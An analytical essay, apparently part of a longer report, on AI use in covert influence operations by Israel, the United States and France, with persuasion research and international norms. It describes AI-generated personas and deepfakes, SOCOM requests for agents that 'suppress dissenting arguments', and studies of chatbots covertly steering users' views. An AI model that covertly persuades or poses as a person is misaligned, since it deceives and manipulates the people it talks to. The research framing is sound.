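Someone who reads propaganda from a fake foreign account usually never learns who wrote it, and cannot make the state behind it explain itself in court, as someone who writes to a police decoy can. The public learns about covert influence operations from platforms, outside researchers, leaks and, occasionally, officials. Investigators have to show that the accounts are inauthentic, meaning that they misrepresent who runs them. They also have to attribute the operation, which means judging who is behind it and stating how confident they are. An investigation can show that accounts are inauthentic without establishing who runs them.

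Israel has more known cases involving AI than any other democracy, including the most recent ones. The American military used AI-generated profile pictures years ago and has since asked industry for much more.

### PRISONBREAK

On 23 June 2025, near the end of the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, Israeli aircraft bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Human Rights Watch puts the strikes between 11:17 and 12:18 local time. At 12:05, an X account called KarNiloufar posted an AI-generated video of a blast at the prison gate. Several international news outlets republished it as real, and BBC Persian later flagged it as fabricated.

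Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, traced the video to a network of 53 X accounts that they call PRISONBREAK. The accounts posed as ordinary Iranians who wanted to overthrow the Islamic Republic. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, a co-author, first noticed 37 accounts that posted at the same hours, through the same version of X, with identical strings of hashtags. The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to human rights, then widened the search.

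Eighteen minutes after the last strike, the accounts began telling people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, and said the area was safe. One post included a second video that mixed AI imagery with apparently real footage of officials abusing detainees. That post got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes, while the others got almost no attention. The appeal failed, and Iranian security forces took control of the prison that afternoon.

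The network used AI in much of its other work. Two days into the war it posted a video of a queue at a cash machine turning into a riot, in which one person's body blurs and loses its shape. In August it shared a clip in which three singers, who had all been jailed for supporting the protests of 2022 and 2023, appeared to perform a well-known protest song with new words calling for revolution. One of them, the rapper Toomaj Salehi, has a neck tattoo that appears twice in one shot and vanishes in another. A cruder video showed Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, stealing water from a baby.

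Much of the deception needed no AI. The operators cropped other people's protest clips, claimed to have filmed them in their own neighbourhoods, and put the sound of one clip over the video of another. They also forged a BBC Persian headline about officials fleeing the country. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that many of the accounts had AI-generated profile photos, but Fittarelli and colleagues found the opposite. Thirty of the 53 photos hid the person's face, and most of the 53 turned up on Pinterest. The accounts are therefore only loosely synthetic personas, because the operators used AI mostly to fake events rather than the people who claimed to witness them.

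Their reach is hard to judge because the operators inflated it. They placed posts in large discussion groups on X, including one whose 17,600 members promise to follow each other, and may also have paid for promotion. Videos of Iranians supposedly shouting "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies got 20,000 to 60,000 views each, far more than the network's usual posts, but few people responded. The singers' video had 466 views on YouTube.

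The prison gate video spread furthest because journalists shared it. Gideon Sa'ar, Israel's foreign minister, also reposted it an hour after it appeared and never withdrew the post. Alberto Fittarelli, who led the research for Citizen Lab's *Prison Break* (2025), said in an interview that the campaign "never had any traction in real life".

### How firm is the attribution to Israel?

There is strong evidence that a single professional team ran the accounts. Nearly all of them were created in 2023, but 99.5% of their posts came after January 2025. About half had registered with the same unusual email domain. At least three quarters of the posts came from X's desktop site, although most people use X on a phone. Posting also rose and fell with the working day in the Middle East. Unconnected dissidents would be very unlikely to share all of these patterns by chance.

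To judge who employed that team, Fittarelli and colleagues used a method from American intelligence called the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists rival explanations and marks whether each piece of evidence fits each one, counts against it or could go either way. Evidence that fits every explanation is useless for choosing between them, so the explanation with the least evidence against it wins. Their ten pieces of evidence came out like this:

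| Who ran PRISONBREAK? | Fits | Could go either way | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli government or its contractor | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| US government | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Another government | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The strongest evidence is the timing. KarNiloufar posted the gate video 48 minutes after the strikes began, while they were still going on, and one minute before the first genuine clip of the damage that Fittarelli and colleagues could find on X. They infer that the operators knew about the attack in advance and had prepared their material. Hardly any government except Israel's could have known.

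This inference is weaker than it looks, because in mid-2025 anyone with a photograph of the gate and an image-animation tool could have made a short clip within minutes. Fittarelli and colleagues accept that a professional group might have worked that fast, though they think it less likely. The second video is harder to explain as quick work because it was professionally edited and appeared within an hour of the last strike.

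The evidence against American responsibility is weaker than the evidence against other governments' responsibility. Only one item in the table counts against it, a parallel campaign for regime change that others had attributed to Israel, and that attribution could also be wrong. The text also cites the working hours, Sa'ar's repost and the network's promotion of a pro-Israeli account as evidence against American responsibility, but the table marks all three as facts that could count for or against it. The researchers rate the likelihood of American responsibility as "medium-high" and of Israeli responsibility as "high", which can't both be true if only one government did it. A safer conclusion is that Israel is far more likely to be responsible than any third government, and more likely than the United States by a smaller margin.

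The pro-Israeli account TelAviv_Tehran features Sarina, an openly AI-generated reporter who urges Iranians to revolt. Four minutes after the gate video appeared, the account posted its own AI video of Evin burning. The researchers could see 83 of the accounts that had shared one of its posts. Of these, 70 looked like accounts that sell engagement, and all 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK. The researchers have medium confidence that the two operations coordinated. That level of confidence seems right, since two unrelated clients could have hired the same seller.

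New evidence could overturn the attribution. The researchers compared the gate video with genuine footage on X, so someone might still find an earlier copy from another source, perhaps on Telegram. That would remove most of the evidence for advance knowledge. X could also release its records of sign-up emails, login locations and payments, which would outweigh anything outsiders can infer. The lab sent X the list of accounts on 30 September 2025 and had received no reply when it published.

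The third possibility is an Iranian exile group. The table lists only governments, but a well-funded opposition group with paid staff in the region would also explain the fluent Persian, the office hours and the calls for revolt. It would have had to be tipped off about the strike or work very quickly. Israel's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to CyberScoop's request for comment for *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran*.

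### The network promoting Reza Pahlavi

In October 2025 the Israeli newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker reported on another Persian-language campaign run from Israel. It promoted Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last Shah. People with direct knowledge of the campaign told the newspapers it had recruited native Persian speakers to run fake accounts on X and Instagram. According to Dawn's summary, the staff used AI tools to write messages and generate content, which probably puts the campaign at level 3.

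A private contractor ran the network with support from the Israeli government, according to L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly funded campaign to restore Tehran's monarchy*. Some of those involved also felt pressure to promote Gila Gamliel, a minister from Benjamin Netanyahu's Likud party who had hosted Pahlavi in Israel in 2023. Her interest in the project makes state involvement more plausible, but it doesn't show who in the government approved the money or whether they knew about the fake accounts.

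The best-known piece of AI content was a video of Netanyahu, Gamliel and Pahlavi walking through a "Free Tehran". It showed an imagined future, so viewers could not have mistaken it for news. The deceptive part was its huge audience figures, which were probably bought.

Insiders described who paid for this network and who wrote its posts, whereas the Citizen Lab had no insiders on PRISONBREAK and worked from the accounts themselves. Some PRISONBREAK accounts also used the hashtag #KingRezaPahlavi and shared Pahlavi's speeches. L'Orient Today partly treats the two networks as one, but the shared hashtag is weak evidence of a shared operator because genuine monarchists use it too.

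### The Mossad and the 2026 war

Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, has since admitted to running fake accounts against Iran. In *Secret Mossad branch revealed*, Ilnai (2026) interviewed a man identified only as O., who founded the service's influence branch in 2021 and led it until early 2026. The branch's mandate covered Iran and Lebanon.

One of its early operations succeeded without AI. In November 2022 it leaked a photograph that the Mossad had held since 2011. The photograph showed Rostam Ghasemi, an Iranian minister, embracing a woman who was not his wife and wore no headscarf. Iranians were then protesting over the death of Mahsa Amini, whom the morality police had arrested over her headscarf, and Ghasemi resigned within days. O. called such operations much cheaper than assassination.

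Before the US-Israeli war on Iran began in February 2026, the branch built what Ilnai calls a "poison machine", a set of fictitious social media accounts that spread material meant to destabilise the regime. It recruited real influencers, some of them inside Iran, and created others with AI. O. said the work intensified because his staff expected military action to give it a further push.

The Mossad had planned to be ready for the war in May 2026, but the war came sooner. Protests that broke out among the merchants of Tehran's bazaar in December 2025 helped persuade President Trump to act early. The branch had focused on young people and Pahlavi's supporters and had no link to the merchants. Ilnai reported in *Mossad's Iran regime-change gamble reaches its moment of truth* (2026) that the hoped-for uprising had not come by June 2026, although the Mossad's outgoing director still believed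 the regime could fall by the end of the year.

The interview with the man in charge provides the firmest attribution of any Israeli case, but it contains little that anyone can check. The sentence about AI-made influencers is Ilnai's own, not a quotation from O. It includes no account names or details on whether AI made the influencers' faces, voices or posts. O. also has reasons to exaggerate, both to defend the branch he built and to make Iranians wonder which influencers are real. The case therefore counts as reported use.

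The interview makes it more likely that Israel sponsored PRISONBREAK, because it confirms that an Israeli agency was running fictitious accounts against the same regime. It does not show which agency was responsible. Ilnai writes that regime change was not among the Mossad's objectives in June 2025, but PRISONBREAK was already calling for revolt that month. Either the branch was acting ahead of official policy, which is possible given O.'s account, or someone else in Israel ran the network.

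### STOIC

The Tel Aviv marketing firm STOIC targeted audiences in democracies friendly to Israel. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to the firm. The people using them had generated articles and comments about the war in Gaza, and fake accounts then posted this material on Facebook, Instagram, X and websites. They had also used OpenAI's models to invent people, with names and biographies to match a given age, sex and location.

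The campaign mainly addressed Americans and Canadians. Its posts called for the release of the hostages Hamas had taken, criticised campus protests against Israel's military operations and attacked the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, according to CyberScoop. Its operators also briefly produced material about India's election. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts. It found that many of their comments, probably AI-generated, appeared on the pages of news organisations and public figures. About 2,000 accounts followed the Instagram profiles and about 500 followed the Facebook pages.

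Two companies with access to their own users' records independently identified STOIC as the firm behind the campaign, so that link is solid. The evidence linking the campaign to the Israeli state comes from journalism. In June 2024 The New York Times, citing officials and documents, reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign and allocated about $2 million to it. The ministry denied involvement and any connection with STOIC.

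The ministry probably had a role, but this has not been proven because the public has not seen the documents. The newspaper relied on those documents and several officials, which together are better evidence than a bare denial from the body they implicate. The denial and the newspaper's account can't both be right, and a contract or bank transfer would settle the matter. David Agranovich of Meta told CyberScoop that hiring such firms hides the client. If the ministry had run the accounts from its own offices, OpenAI and Meta might have been able to see that.

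### American accounts with AI faces

In August 2022 the analysis company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described a network of accounts that Twitter and Meta had recently taken down. The accounts had promoted American interests to people in the Middle East and Central Asia for almost five years, some posing as independent news outlets and others as private individuals. The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* describes some of the content, including a claim that Iran was stealing the organs of Afghan civilians.

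Some of the profile pictures showed faces generated by the same kind of AI software as those on ThisPersonDoesNotExist. The eyes in such pictures are usually at the same spot in the frame, which helps investigators find the pictures in batches. This was level 1, with people writing every post.

Few people paid attention. The average tweet got less than one like, and only about a fifth of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The researchers did not name a sponsor at first, but Meta later linked the network to people associated with the US military. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (2024) attributes the network to US Central Command, which had bought software for 500 false identities over a decade earlier. No public evidence shows that the two programmes were connected.

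There are no reports that the US military used AI in its most notorious influence campaign. Reuters revealed in June 2024 that the military had used fake accounts in 2020 and 2021 to turn Filipinos against China's Covid vaccine, the first available to them. Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on X. The posts called the vaccine fake, although the World Health Organization considered it safe and effective. According to The Intercept, Jonathan Braga, the general in charge of special operations in the Pacific, had pressed his superiors in Washington to fight back against China online.

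A senior Defense Department official confirmed to Reuters that the military had secretly disparaged the vaccine. The campaign ended before chatbots that write fluent posts became widely available. A language model could now write the same Tagalog slogans in seconds, which would save the military money but would not change the nature of the campaign.

### France

In December 2020 Facebook removed 84 Facebook accounts, 14 Instagram accounts and a few pages and groups that it linked to people associated with the French military. The accounts posed as locals in the Central African Republic and Mali, and to a lesser extent in other African countries. They praised France's role and attacked Russia's. About 5,000 accounts followed the pages. Facebook removed rival Russian networks at the same time. The French and Russian accounts had been commenting on each other's posts and accusing each other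 of being fake.

Facebook reported no AI-made content in the French operation, so the operation is relevant here mainly because it shows that Israel and the United States are not the only democracies to have used covert accounts. Facebook's phrase "people associated with the military" leaves open whether commanders ordered the operation, and the company published no evidence that they did.

| Operation | Likely sponsor | Audience | What AI made | Known reach | Attribution |
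|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISONBREAK, 2025 | Israeli agency or contractor | Iranians | Videos | Up to 60,000 views a post, partly inflated | Likely, inferred from timing and behaviour |
| Pahlavi network | Contractor with Israeli state support | Iranians | Messages and video | Large but probably bought | Reported by insiders |
| "Poison machine", 2026 | Mossad | Iranians | Some influencers | Unpublished | Firm: its former head spoke |
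| STOIC, 2024 | STOIC, reportedly for an Israeli ministry | Americans and Canadians | Comments, articles, biographies | About 2,500 followers on Meta's platforms | Firm for STOIC, denied by the ministry |
| Accounts exposed in 2022 | US military | Middle East and Central Asia | Profile pictures | Less than one like per tweet | Firm |
| Philippines, 2020–21 | US military | Filipinos | Nothing reported | Unknown | Firm: an official confirmed it |
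| French network, 2020 | People tied to the French military | Mainly Central African Republic and Mali | Nothing reported | About 5,000 followers | Firm for the people, open for the command |

The table over-represents countries that outsiders have examined. CyberScoop notes that Western security companies and news outlets can treat disinformation as mainly something autocracies do, and analysts who expect to find Russian or Chinese accounts may not look as hard for British or Indian ones.

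### What US Special Operations Command has asked for

Special Operations Command oversees America's elite units and much of the military's propaganda abroad, which the Pentagon calls military information support operations. In *Military Information Support Operations* (Richards), a programme manager at the command defines them as planned efforts to convey selected information to foreign audiences to influence their emotions, reasoning and ultimately behaviour. The command publishes lists of technology it would like to buy, and The Intercept has reported on three such requests that involve AI.

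The 2023 report covered a list that the command had updated the previous October. The command wanted deepfake videos that could carry messages through unusual channels. It also wanted to take over internet-connected household devices to learn which messages local people would accept.

The 2024 request sought personas of people who do not exist. Each needed several facial expressions, photos good enough for an identity document, and selfie videos with matching fake backgrounds that social media algorithms could not detect. These features would help a persona pass the identity checks that catch ordinary fake accounts. The stated purpose was to gather information from public online forums, which resembles police infiltration more than propaganda, but the technology would not stop an operator from using the same persona for both.

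In 2025 the command asked for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, to expand its influence operations. The agents would collect and analyse posts, reply to them, "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material that friendly messages could cite. They would also examine the profiles of people who try to discredit American messages and write messages to influence them individually. The command also wanted models of whole societies on which to test a campaign before launching it.

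Dan Lessard, a spokesman for the command, told The Intercept that it requires human oversight and decision-making for all AI and does not target the American public. But the command wrote in the document that it wanted agents because the online world moves too fast for its personnel to keep up, which is hard to reconcile with Lessard's assurance about oversight. If an officer has to approve each reply (level 3), the officer still limits the speed. If the software replies at its own speed (level 4), human oversight can only mean setting the rules beforehand and reading the results afterwards.

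Central Command bought its false identities within about a year of requesting them, but no public contract since 2023 has clearly matched any of Special Operations Command's three requests.

The closest match to the 2025 request is a research award to Aptima, which will study how to track narratives and measure how audiences respond to them across social platforms. The award covers the monitoring part of the request but not the messaging part. USSOCOM also extended a contract with Legion Intelligence for generative AI on its secure and classified networks (Taylor, 2025, *Generative AI contract extended between Legion and USSOCOM for secure network operations*). In October 2026 it gave Smack Technologies a deal for a prototype to support joint military campaigns. *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026) describes the deal as part of a push to adopt the most advanced AI quickly.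 Neither the Legion contract nor the Smack deal has a publicly stated link to propaganda.

In May 2026, another Pentagon office, the Strategic Capabilities Office, came closer to the 2025 wording when it invited companies to discuss a project against hostile information operations, in a notice listed by Govly (2026). Most of the project is defensive, such as detecting deepfakes and coordinated fake accounts, but the office also wants models of populations and tools for spreading messages across media platforms. The notice was only an invitation, so it too counts as planned use.

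Soldiers have at least one working tool, Ghost Machine, which clones a voice from a short sample and runs on a gaming laptop. An instructor in Army psychological operations demonstrated it in April 2024. In war, troops could use it to mimic enemy soldiers and encourage others to defect, according to Nextgov's *How Army special operators use deepfakes and drones* (2024). Instructors use it for training, and no public report describes its use in a real operation. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025), from the command's university, urges special forces to add deepfake counter-messaging to their doctrine, which suggests that they had not fully done so by late 2025.

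The public description of the contract most likely to involve covert accounts doesn't mention AI. In 2024 U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM) awarded General Dynamics Information Technology a $493 million task order, with SOSi as a major subcontractor, according to WashingtonExec's *SOSi to Support GDIT on $493M SOCOM Contract* (2024). Reuters reported that General Dynamics had worked on the anti-vaccine campaign and that the new task order would pay for more clandestine influence work. A contractor paid for a service can choose its own software, so its staff could draft posts with a language model without the military ever publishing a request for one.

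## What does covert influence gain, and what does it do to the norms against it?

No government behind the operations above has published evidence that its fake accounts changed what people believed. The evidence that AI can change minds comes mostly from experiments where researchers pay people to read an article or talk to a chatbot, then compare their opinions with those of people who did neither. Those experiments find large effects, while studies of ordinary users find small ones. How much a democracy would give up by stopping covert influence depends largely on that gap.

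### What AI achieves when people pay attention

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared six articles from covert Iranian and Russian campaigns with versions written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults about the articles' main claims, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Among people who had not read an article on the subject, 24.4% agreed, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's versions. When a fluent English speaker improved the instructions to GPT-3 and kept the best of three versions, agreement rose to 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so current models would probably do better in the same survey.

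In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a real campaign run through DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. The site copied its stories from other sites until 20 September 2023, when it began rewriting them with OpenAI's software. They found that it then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before the switch. They showed articles from both periods to 880 Americans, who found them about equally persuasive and the site equally credible. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, but AI seems to have increased their output without making the articles less persuasive or the site less credible.

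Conversation persuades people more than a written message does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues in experiments with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, a chat moved participants' ratings 9.4 points more than those of a control group. GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. In one group surveyed again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

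The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which US Special Operations Command wants to do for each of its critics, was one of the weaker methods and added less than one point.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare and competed for cash prizes. The AI was more persuasive by 4.6 points. Its advantage was volume. It replied almost at once with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it.

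A synthetic persona posing as a student in Tehran gives itself away if it answers every message instantly with 300 words of statistics. An operator would have to slow it down, and would lose the AI's lead over the best humans. The persona would still argue about as well as a coached champion, though, and one operator could run a great many of them.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which a chat averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The chats that changed the most minds were not the ones that won the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.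 PRISONBREAK's call to free the inmates of Evin Prison was probably limited in the same way. At best, it could have moved Iranians who already wanted the regime gone, and walking up to a bombed prison is far riskier than signing a petition.

### Why so little of this reaches real audiences

In all these experiments, researchers paid people for their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured the effect of AI persuasion without such payment. They built their own chatbot service and had 3,160 American voters use it for a month to become familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with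 a chatbot that argued openly.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views vary. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a plan to pay everyone $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion shifted opinion by one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

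The hidden arguments failed partly because four in ten of the group never saw one, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But people who did see one barely changed their views, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a full argument. Users also rated the manipulated chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The operator of a fake account can raise any subject at any time, while a chatbot has to wait for an opening. But he starts as a stranger, without the month of familiarity that Velez's team built up, and anyone can scroll past his posts.

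Data from the 2016 US election suggest that most people never see covert foreign accounts or aren't swayed by them. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked survey answers from 1,496 Americans to the posts in their feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and strong Republicans, who already leaned the way Russia wanted, saw the most. In the last month of the campaign, the average user got four Russian posts a day and 106 from national news media. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in opinions or votes. An observational study can't exclude a small effect, but this one makes a large effect unlikely.

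Cheap AI has not obviously made covert influence more effective. *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), reviewed nine campaigns, most of them pro-Russian or pro-Chinese. It found that AI had made the campaigns faster and bigger, but the output was poor, with broken grammar, watermarked profile pictures and presenters whose lips did not match their words. One pro-China network of YouTube channels collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but some of its videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts.

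Graphika's sample is biased toward careless operators, because researchers catch them first, and it would miss a well-made persona. Crude campaigns also occasionally spread widely by luck. DC Weekly helped spread a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it, including members of Congress. The fake video of the Evin gate spread through journalists. Both relied on people with real audiences to spread them.

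Reaching an audience is probably also the largest expense. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that winning one vote in the real world costs about $48 with AI chats and $100 with conventional campaigning. The model itself costs around five cents a conversation. At the assumed effect of five percentage points, it takes 20 conversations to win a vote, so the software accounts for one dollar of the $48. Most of the rest presumably pays for getting people to talk to the chatbot, so a state that automates its writers saves on the cheapest part of the operation.

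### What democracies have signed

Democracies have repeatedly committed themselves against such campaigns. The UN Human Rights Council draft resolution *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (2022) lists the United States, Britain, France and Germany among its sponsors. The council adopted a text that called on states to "refrain from conducting or sponsoring disinformation campaigns domestically or internationally", according to Power Law Africa's *UN Human Rights Council passes resolution on disinformation* (2022).

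The same four countries were among the 34 that endorsed the Global Declaration on Information Integrity Online in 2023, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement by Canada and the Netherlands* (2023). The declaration, which Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) reproduces in *Global Declaration on Information Integrity Online*, treats disinformation campaigns "by state and non-state actors" as a threat to counter. The French Foreign Ministry's *Paris Declaration on Multilateral Action for Information Integrity and Independent Media* accepts that AI can be useful but warns that it could spread more disinformation.

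The newest text is a Human Rights Council resolution of 6 July 2026, adopted by consensus. In it, the council urged governments not to run or sponsor disinformation campaigns at home or abroad "for political or other purposes", according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression*. The United States and Israel, the two democracies with the most documented AI operations, do not sit on the council and so were not part of the consensus.

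None of these texts is legally binding, and all of them depend on the word "disinformation", which has no agreed legal definition. The European Union uses a broader term, "foreign information manipulation and interference". It covers coordinated, deliberate manipulation, so it can apply to a network of fake accounts even if every post is true.

### What the law forbids

Binding law is narrower than the norms against covert influence. Customary international law bars a state from intervening in another's internal affairs, but the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that intervention must involve coercion over something a state may decide for itself, such as its political system. Most fake accounts probably don't meet that test, because people can ignore a propaganda post.

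In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that no state may incite subversive or armed activities aimed at the violent overthrow of another government, and lawyers widely treat the declaration as stating customary law. PRISONBREAK's posts urging Iranians to break open a prison during a war come much closer to violating this rule than the Philippine vaccine posts do, although the vaccine posts may have endangered more people.

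Treaties on propaganda add little to the norms against covert influence, partly because some democracies have declined to be fully bound by them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to ban propaganda for war, but the United States and several other democracies made reservations to protect free speech. A 1936 convention prohibits radio broadcasts that incite a foreign population against its government, or that the broadcaster ought to know are false. The United States never joined, and Britain and France left in the 1980s.

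In war, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, permits ruses, including misinformation. It forbids perfidy, which means winning an enemy's trust by pretending to have legal protection, for instance as a civilian, in order to kill, injure or capture them. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but militaries generally accept both rules as customary law.

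### Does covert use weaken the commitments?

Critics claim that democracies are hypocritical to use covert influence, that others will copy them, and that their fakes help liars dismiss real evidence. Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

Hypocrisy is the easiest charge to establish. Venezuela refused to back the 2022 resolution, alleging that some sponsors ran disinformation campaigns themselves, according to UN News' *UN’s rights council adopts ‘fake news’ resolution* (2022). Its government had its own reasons to resist scrutiny, but it was right about at least one sponsor, the United States, whose military's fake accounts were exposed that August. The charge fits Israel less well, since Israel does not appear among the draft's sponsors or the 34 states that endorsed the 2023 declaration.

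In July 2026 the council adopted almost the same words again, after Reuters had exposed the vaccine campaign and the Citizen Lab had exposed PRISONBREAK. This is weak evidence against the prediction that hypocrisy loosens such commitments, because a government can easily support a non-binding text and then ignore it. The clearest American retreat came in 2025, when the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. The administration's stated reason was that such work censored Americans, which is unrelated to covert accounts abroad.

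The argument that rivals imitate democracies is weaker still, because the rivals began early. *The Future of Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, a chapter by Littell, a researcher at the US Army's cyber institute, cites a count of 70 other countries that increased their funding for such campaigns after Russia's interference in 2016. In the documented cases, democracies copied their rivals. The American general in charge of special operations in the Pacific wanted to respond to China, and French accounts in Africa sparred with Russian ones. Democracies may still be setting an example for smaller states or for each other, but nobody has traced a campaign to such an example.

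The third claim concerns the liar's dividend, a term from the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. Once people know that fakes exist, a guilty person can call real evidence fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to the International Criminal Court, where a commander could claim that a recording of him giving an unlawful order was made with a cloned voice. He could gain from this even if he did not convince the judges. This is a prediction and does not rest on a count of trials where it has happened.

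Five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults tested the liar's dividend in politics. Politicians who falsely dismissed a true scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. These false denials worked mainly against written reports and mostly failed against video, and they did not generally lower trust in the media. But the experiments predate today's AI video, and viewers who know how good it has become may be more likely to doubt a recording.

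People may also never ask whether a recording was made with AI. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on a fake recording of Sudan's military leader, which an Israeli news presenter shared on X in 2024. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. Most people judged the recording by who had posted it and by their own politics. If that holds elsewhere, being caught making a deepfake damages a government's credibility more than the general spread of deepfakes does.

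The Israeli strike on Evin prison shows how the damage could happen. Human Rights Watch called the strike an apparent war crime, so a court may one day want footage of it. But one of the first videos that news outlets shared was a fake, probably made for Israel, and anyone who wants to cast doubt on the genuine clips can now point to it. There is no public case of someone escaping blame by pointing to a democracy's fake, so for now this harm is plausible but not shown.

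### The case for doing it anyway

Defenders of covert influence can argue that a true statement under a false name is not a lie. Their best example is the Mossad's leak of a real photograph of an Iranian minister, from which Iranians learned something true about a man who helped govern them. A 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues also supports their case. Telling a model to use made-up information made it no more persuasive, so a state that stuck to the truth would lose little.

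In the same experiments, however, the settings that made models most persuasive also made them less accurate. When every setting was tuned for persuasion, nearly 30% of the models' claims were inaccurate. An operator who promised accuracy would have to check each message, which would bring back the labour that AI was meant to save. Most of the known operations did not try to be accurate. Their material included a forged BBC headline, a fake explosion and posts calling a sound vaccine fake.

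A false name also misleads by itself, because readers use the source to judge the argument. If a post begins "as an Iranian mother", the rest of it relies on that claim. People object to this even when the stakes are low. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit forum whose members go there to have their views challenged. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) recounts the complaints about the invented identities, the ban on the accounts, the formal warning for the lead researcher, and the statement by Reddit's chief lawyer that the project was "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

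The wartime defence is legally sound but narrow. It covers misleading Iranian commanders about where an attack will come, but it fits posts aimed at civilians much less well. PRISONBREAK told civilians that the area around a newly bombed prison was safe, which is hard to reconcile with the duty of attackers under the rules of war to take constant care to spare civilians. Most of the other operations took place outside any war between the sponsor and the country it targeted. The United States was not at war with the Philippines, and the Mossad built its "poison machine" before the 2026 war began.

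Rivals will run influence campaigns whatever democracies do, but it doesn't follow that democracies should respond in kind. According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI images exaggerating their military strength during the 2025–2026 conflict. Fake American accounts do not remove Iranian ones, and no public evidence suggests that they deter Iran. The better argument is that a rival's message needs an answer, and a government can give one under its own name.

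In a study by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that argued openly shifted participants' views ten times as far as a stealthy one, even though they could tell it was trying to persuade them. Knowing that someone wants to change your mind therefore offers little protection. But the participants did not think a foreign government was behind the chatbot. An Iranian who would listen to an argument from another Iranian may reject the same argument from Israel, so hiding the sponsor helps most in cases like this.

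The last argument is that a government that refrains from covert influence while others use it gives up whatever its covert accounts would have achieved. Evidence from real audiences suggests that this is usually close to nothing. It could be more in a close election, where a shift of one point matters, or in a country that blocks foreign media. Exposure also does the most harm in those situations. A democracy caught swaying a close vote abroad would find it hard to complain when someone does the same to its own. Restraint therefore seems to give up little in most cases and a lot in a few, and no government has published the figures that would identify those few.

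### Is police deception different?

A police decoy is as deceptive as an online persona posing as an Iranian, but it deceives one person at a time. Only the suspect has to believe that Caleb, the invented boy in the Livonia case, exists, so the deception cannot distort a public debate. The suspect learns the truth when police arrest him, and his lawyer can then challenge the deception in court. The international commitments concern disinformation campaigns and don't cover decoys like this. These differences are enough to distinguish an ordinary sting from covert influence.

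The answer depends on the case reaching court, and most contacts never do. The Cook County bot led to one known arrest. The other people it talked to may have learned from a warning message that police ran the conversation, or may never have found out. Men who answered an advertisement for paid sex have a weak complaint about that, but a trafficking victim whom a persona contacts by mistake has a strong one that no trial would reveal.

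Massive Blue's invented protest recruiter falls on the other side of the line. The people it would meet are not suspects and would probably never end up in court, and the persona would try to change what they do politically. It would differ little from the accounts that told Iranians to revolt, except that police would run it and it would target a government's own citizens.

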